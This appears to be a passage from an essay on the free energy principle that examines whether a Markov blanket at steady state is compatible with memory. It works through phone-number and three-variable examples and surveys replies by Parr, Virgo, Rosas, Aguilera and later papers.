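The memory paper's standard example shows how poor it can be. (The figures for this three-variable example, here and below, are calculated from the published parameters.) At τ = 0.25, if b₀ was one unit higher than expected given the present blanket state, the internal state is on average 0.93 lower and the external state 0.41 higher. Under σ, the lower internal state encodes a belief that the external state is lower. The internal state therefore retains a trace of b₀, but that trace shifts the belief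 about the present external state in the wrong direction.

### Whose knowledge of b₀?

Da Costa and colleagues study a stationary process, so μ and η are independent given b at every moment. But in the same process, as Parr and colleagues found, μ and η can be dependent given both b and b₀.

When τ = 0.25, runs with the same present blanket state can differ in b₀. Among those with the same b₀, μ and η tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.116. Between runs with different b₀, the averages of μ and η move in opposite directions, which contributes −0.116. An observer who doesn't know b₀ sees all these runs mixed together, so the two contributions cancel exactly.

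Someone who knows b₀ can therefore use the link. An experimenter with a record of the stimulus could combine it with a brain recording and make a better guess about the world. In a stationary process the brain can't do this, because any record it keeps of b₀ is already part of μ, and μ as a whole adds no information about η beyond what b provides. This seriously limits the listener with the phone number, who has only their own brain and present sensations to work with.

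Parr and colleagues could reply that organisms are never stationary in this sense. If a population of organisms has not yet relaxed to its steady state, its members' internal and external states may be linked even for an observer who knows nothing about the past. That would give the brain a usable memory. But the theorems of Da Costa and colleagues assume that the process follows the steady-state density at every moment, so they wouldn't apply to the organism while it remembers.

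### A phone number in a box

Virgo and colleagues question whether the steady state has a blanket at all. They argue that there is rarely reason to assume that inside and outside are independent given the present sensory and motor states, and often reason to assume that they are not.

Suppose a person has memorised a phone number and a paper copy lies in a box. Neither the memory nor the copy is currently affecting the person's senses or muscles. If the number is a random seven digits, the memory and the copy share about 16.1 nats of information, but a Markov blanket that holds at that moment would allow them to share none.

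The example doesn't depend on any recent disturbance. Suppose a person spends years memorising numbers written on paper, putting the papers in boxes, then forgetting the numbers and throwing the papers away. At a randomly chosen moment, the number in memory is more likely to match the one in the box than it would be by chance. This could go on indefinitely. The long-run distribution would then contain the link between memory and box, so the system would have a steady state but no Markov blanket.

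"Memory and Markov Blankets" doesn't answer this objection. It shows what can happen if the steady state has a blanket, but gives no evidence that an organism's steady state has one.

On the forum LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel raised the same objection, drawing on work by Rosas and colleagues. In a similar example from the discussion, someone learns a perfect weather forecast for the next month, then enters a completely isolated bunker and keeps track of the date. Because they remember the forecast, their beliefs keep matching the weather as it changes, although nothing passes between them and the outside.

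### Memory of the past and of the present

Given the present blanket state, μ carries no information about the present η, but it can carry a good deal about η at an earlier time. In the version of the three-variable example with an added solenoidal term, inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket. There, given the present blanket state, the internal state has a correlation of 0.74 with the external state one time unit earlier, which amounts to 0.40 nats of information. The external state itself retains almost no trace of its earlier value. If we estimate that value from the present state of the whole system, μ gets a weight of 0.79 and η a weight of only −0.01.

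Such a system could remember a flash of lightning, but not the number in the box, because the number is still on the paper. The blanket also rules out the memory needed for the delayed-response task, since the correct response stays fixed until the trial ends.

### A steady state that drifts

The timescale reply is meant to make room for memories of things that are still true by letting the steady state change. Parr and colleagues point out that summaries of many neurons or synapses change more slowly than the individual units. At each level of summary, the steady-state density could drift while faster activity settles into it. Their simulations have no units of time, so they could describe a system whose steady state is fixed or one whose steady state changes over hours or days. This reply is close to the one Millidge reported, which also involves fast and slow variables.

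In the phone-number example, the slow variables would include the person's synapses and the paper. Neither changes over a minute, and the faster variables could have a blanket. This is a reasonable way to describe perception. But the timescale reply preserves the blanket by leaving out the memory, which is a match between the synapses and the paper. The reply treats both as constants, and the blanket condition doesn't apply to constants. Over several years both would vary, the match would show up as a statistical dependence, and the blanket would fail.

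Parr and colleagues accept that every memory involves a departure from the blanket, "even if some of those transients persist for many years". Someone who still knows their childhood address at eighty has therefore spent a lifetime approaching a steady state. It is hard to see how that steady state can also characterise the person, which was the original reason for assuming one. Millidge similarly argues that no organism is ever strictly in a steady state, because organisms age and die. The assumptions of the free energy principle can only hold approximately, and Millidge regards it as an open question how well the results hold under that approximation.

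### What averages leave out

Aguilera and colleagues raise a difficulty that would remain even if the blanket condition held. The free energy principle relates the gradient of the free energy to the average flow given the blanket state. This average covers all the histories that could have led to that blanket state. Aguilera and colleagues object that averaging in this way disconnects a system from its own history, which helps determine what the system does next.

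In the three-variable example, the average flow of μ is −1 when b = 1. But systems with this blanket state have different values of μ and η, so their flows vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.27. In about 22% of them, the flow pushes μ up instead of down.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the problem in linear systems with weak coupling. They compared the actual path of the most likely external state with the path that the average flow would produce. The two diverged because small fluctuations accumulated, even in a favourable case with very little noise and an agent that observed its environment without affecting it. In a two-variable example, the system spiralled in towards its resting point, although the average flow would have carried it away.

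Friston, Da Costa and Parr have said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, as when neuroscientists average brain responses over repeated trials. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help with memory, because a remembered event is a difference between the histories of systems that now have the same blanket state, and averaging over histories removes that difference. Aguilera and colleagues cite the memory paper for technical points about flows and linear simulations, not for its account of memory.

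### Conditioning on the past

Virgo and colleagues propose conditioning on the blanket's history instead of its present state. They argue that, under mild assumptions, this does make inside and outside independent.

The idealised eye described earlier, in which η drives b and b drives μ, shows why. Given only the present b, μ and η have a correlation of about −0.04. But μ depends only on the path of b and its own noise, so once we know that whole path, η adds no information about μ. The same reasoning applies to the box and the bunker, because whatever the person knows about the number or the weather came in through the senses at some point, and the blanket's history includes that moment.

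One easily overlooked assumption is that no single blanket variable is driven by both internal and external states. The usual equations satisfy it, because external states affect the sensory variables and internal states affect the active ones. The memory paper's example has only one blanket variable, b, which both sides drive. When θ = 0, there is no direct influence between μ and η, and they are independent given the present b. Given the whole history of b, however, their correlation is about −0.05. Each movement of b is evidence about μ and η jointly, so the more of the movement μ explains, the less is left for η to explain. A blanket at one moment therefore doesn't guarantee a blanket over histories, or the reverse.

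The causal blankets of Rosas and colleagues also use the past, but keep only the parts that help predict what happens next. Two possible histories of an agent belong to the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the environment's next step, given the environment's own history. The active variable is the group that contains the agent's actual history. The sensory variable is defined in the same way, by grouping the environment's histories according to what they predict about the agent's next step, given the agent's own history. While someone is only keeping a phone number in mind, histories with different numbers can belong to the same group. They separate when the person is about to dial, because the number then affects the environment's next step.

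Rosas and colleagues prove that a causal blanket always exists and is unique apart from relabelling, even without a steady state. It makes the full histories of agent and environment independent if their joint past explains all the correlation between their next steps. However, the construction uses discrete time and has no explicit link to probabilistic inference. Any division of a system into two parts has a causal blanket, so having one doesn't distinguish an organism from half of a room. Rosas and colleagues suggest comparing divisions by how much of the interaction the blanket fails to capture.

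The free energy literature has moved in a similar direction. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), internal and external paths are conditionally independent, given the initial states, exactly when neither flow depends on the other side's states. Independence at a single moment also requires initial states drawn from the steady-state density and constraints on the solenoidal flow. Ramstead and colleagues, who include four of the memory paper's five authors as well as Millidge, separate a formulation based on paths from one based on states. Only the formulation based on states assumes a steady state, and that assumption allows more conclusions about the form of the flow.

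Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead go further in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) by applying the blanket to paths "and not to steady state distributions". They note that their equations generally don't produce a steady state with a blanket. Ramstead also co-wrote the memory paper, whose paradox arises only for a blanket at steady state.

But replacing states with histories doesn't guarantee that a synchronisation map exists. In the idealised eye, the average internal state given the blanket history is a weighted sum of past blanket states, with weights that shrink as e^(−s) for a state s time units ago. The average external state depends on the present blanket state and on a sum of past ones with weights that shrink faster, as e^(−1.41s). Two histories can therefore produce the same average internal state but different average external states, so no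 function σ can map the average internal state to the average external state. Memory is no longer a problem here, but interpreting internal states as accurate beliefs needs a new argument.

### Which blanket do later papers use?

Recent work has not settled on one definition of the blanket. Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), and the review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* define it at a single moment, as the 2021 paper did. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) combines the same condition with a steady state. The memory objection still applies to all three. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) instead uses independence given blanket paths, though it still requires a steady state for the inside.

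Da Costa and colleagues suggested recording the inside, outside and boundary of a real system over time to test whether the independence holds. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a simulation of reacting and diffusing chemicals, which form spots that grow and divide. The spots violated the blanket condition, even with a chemically motivated memory extension. A free energy calculated for the spots still followed their life cycle, but it closely matched a simple descriptive measure, partly because both depended on spot size. The researchers attribute the pattern to well-behaved chemistry, not to Bayesian inference.
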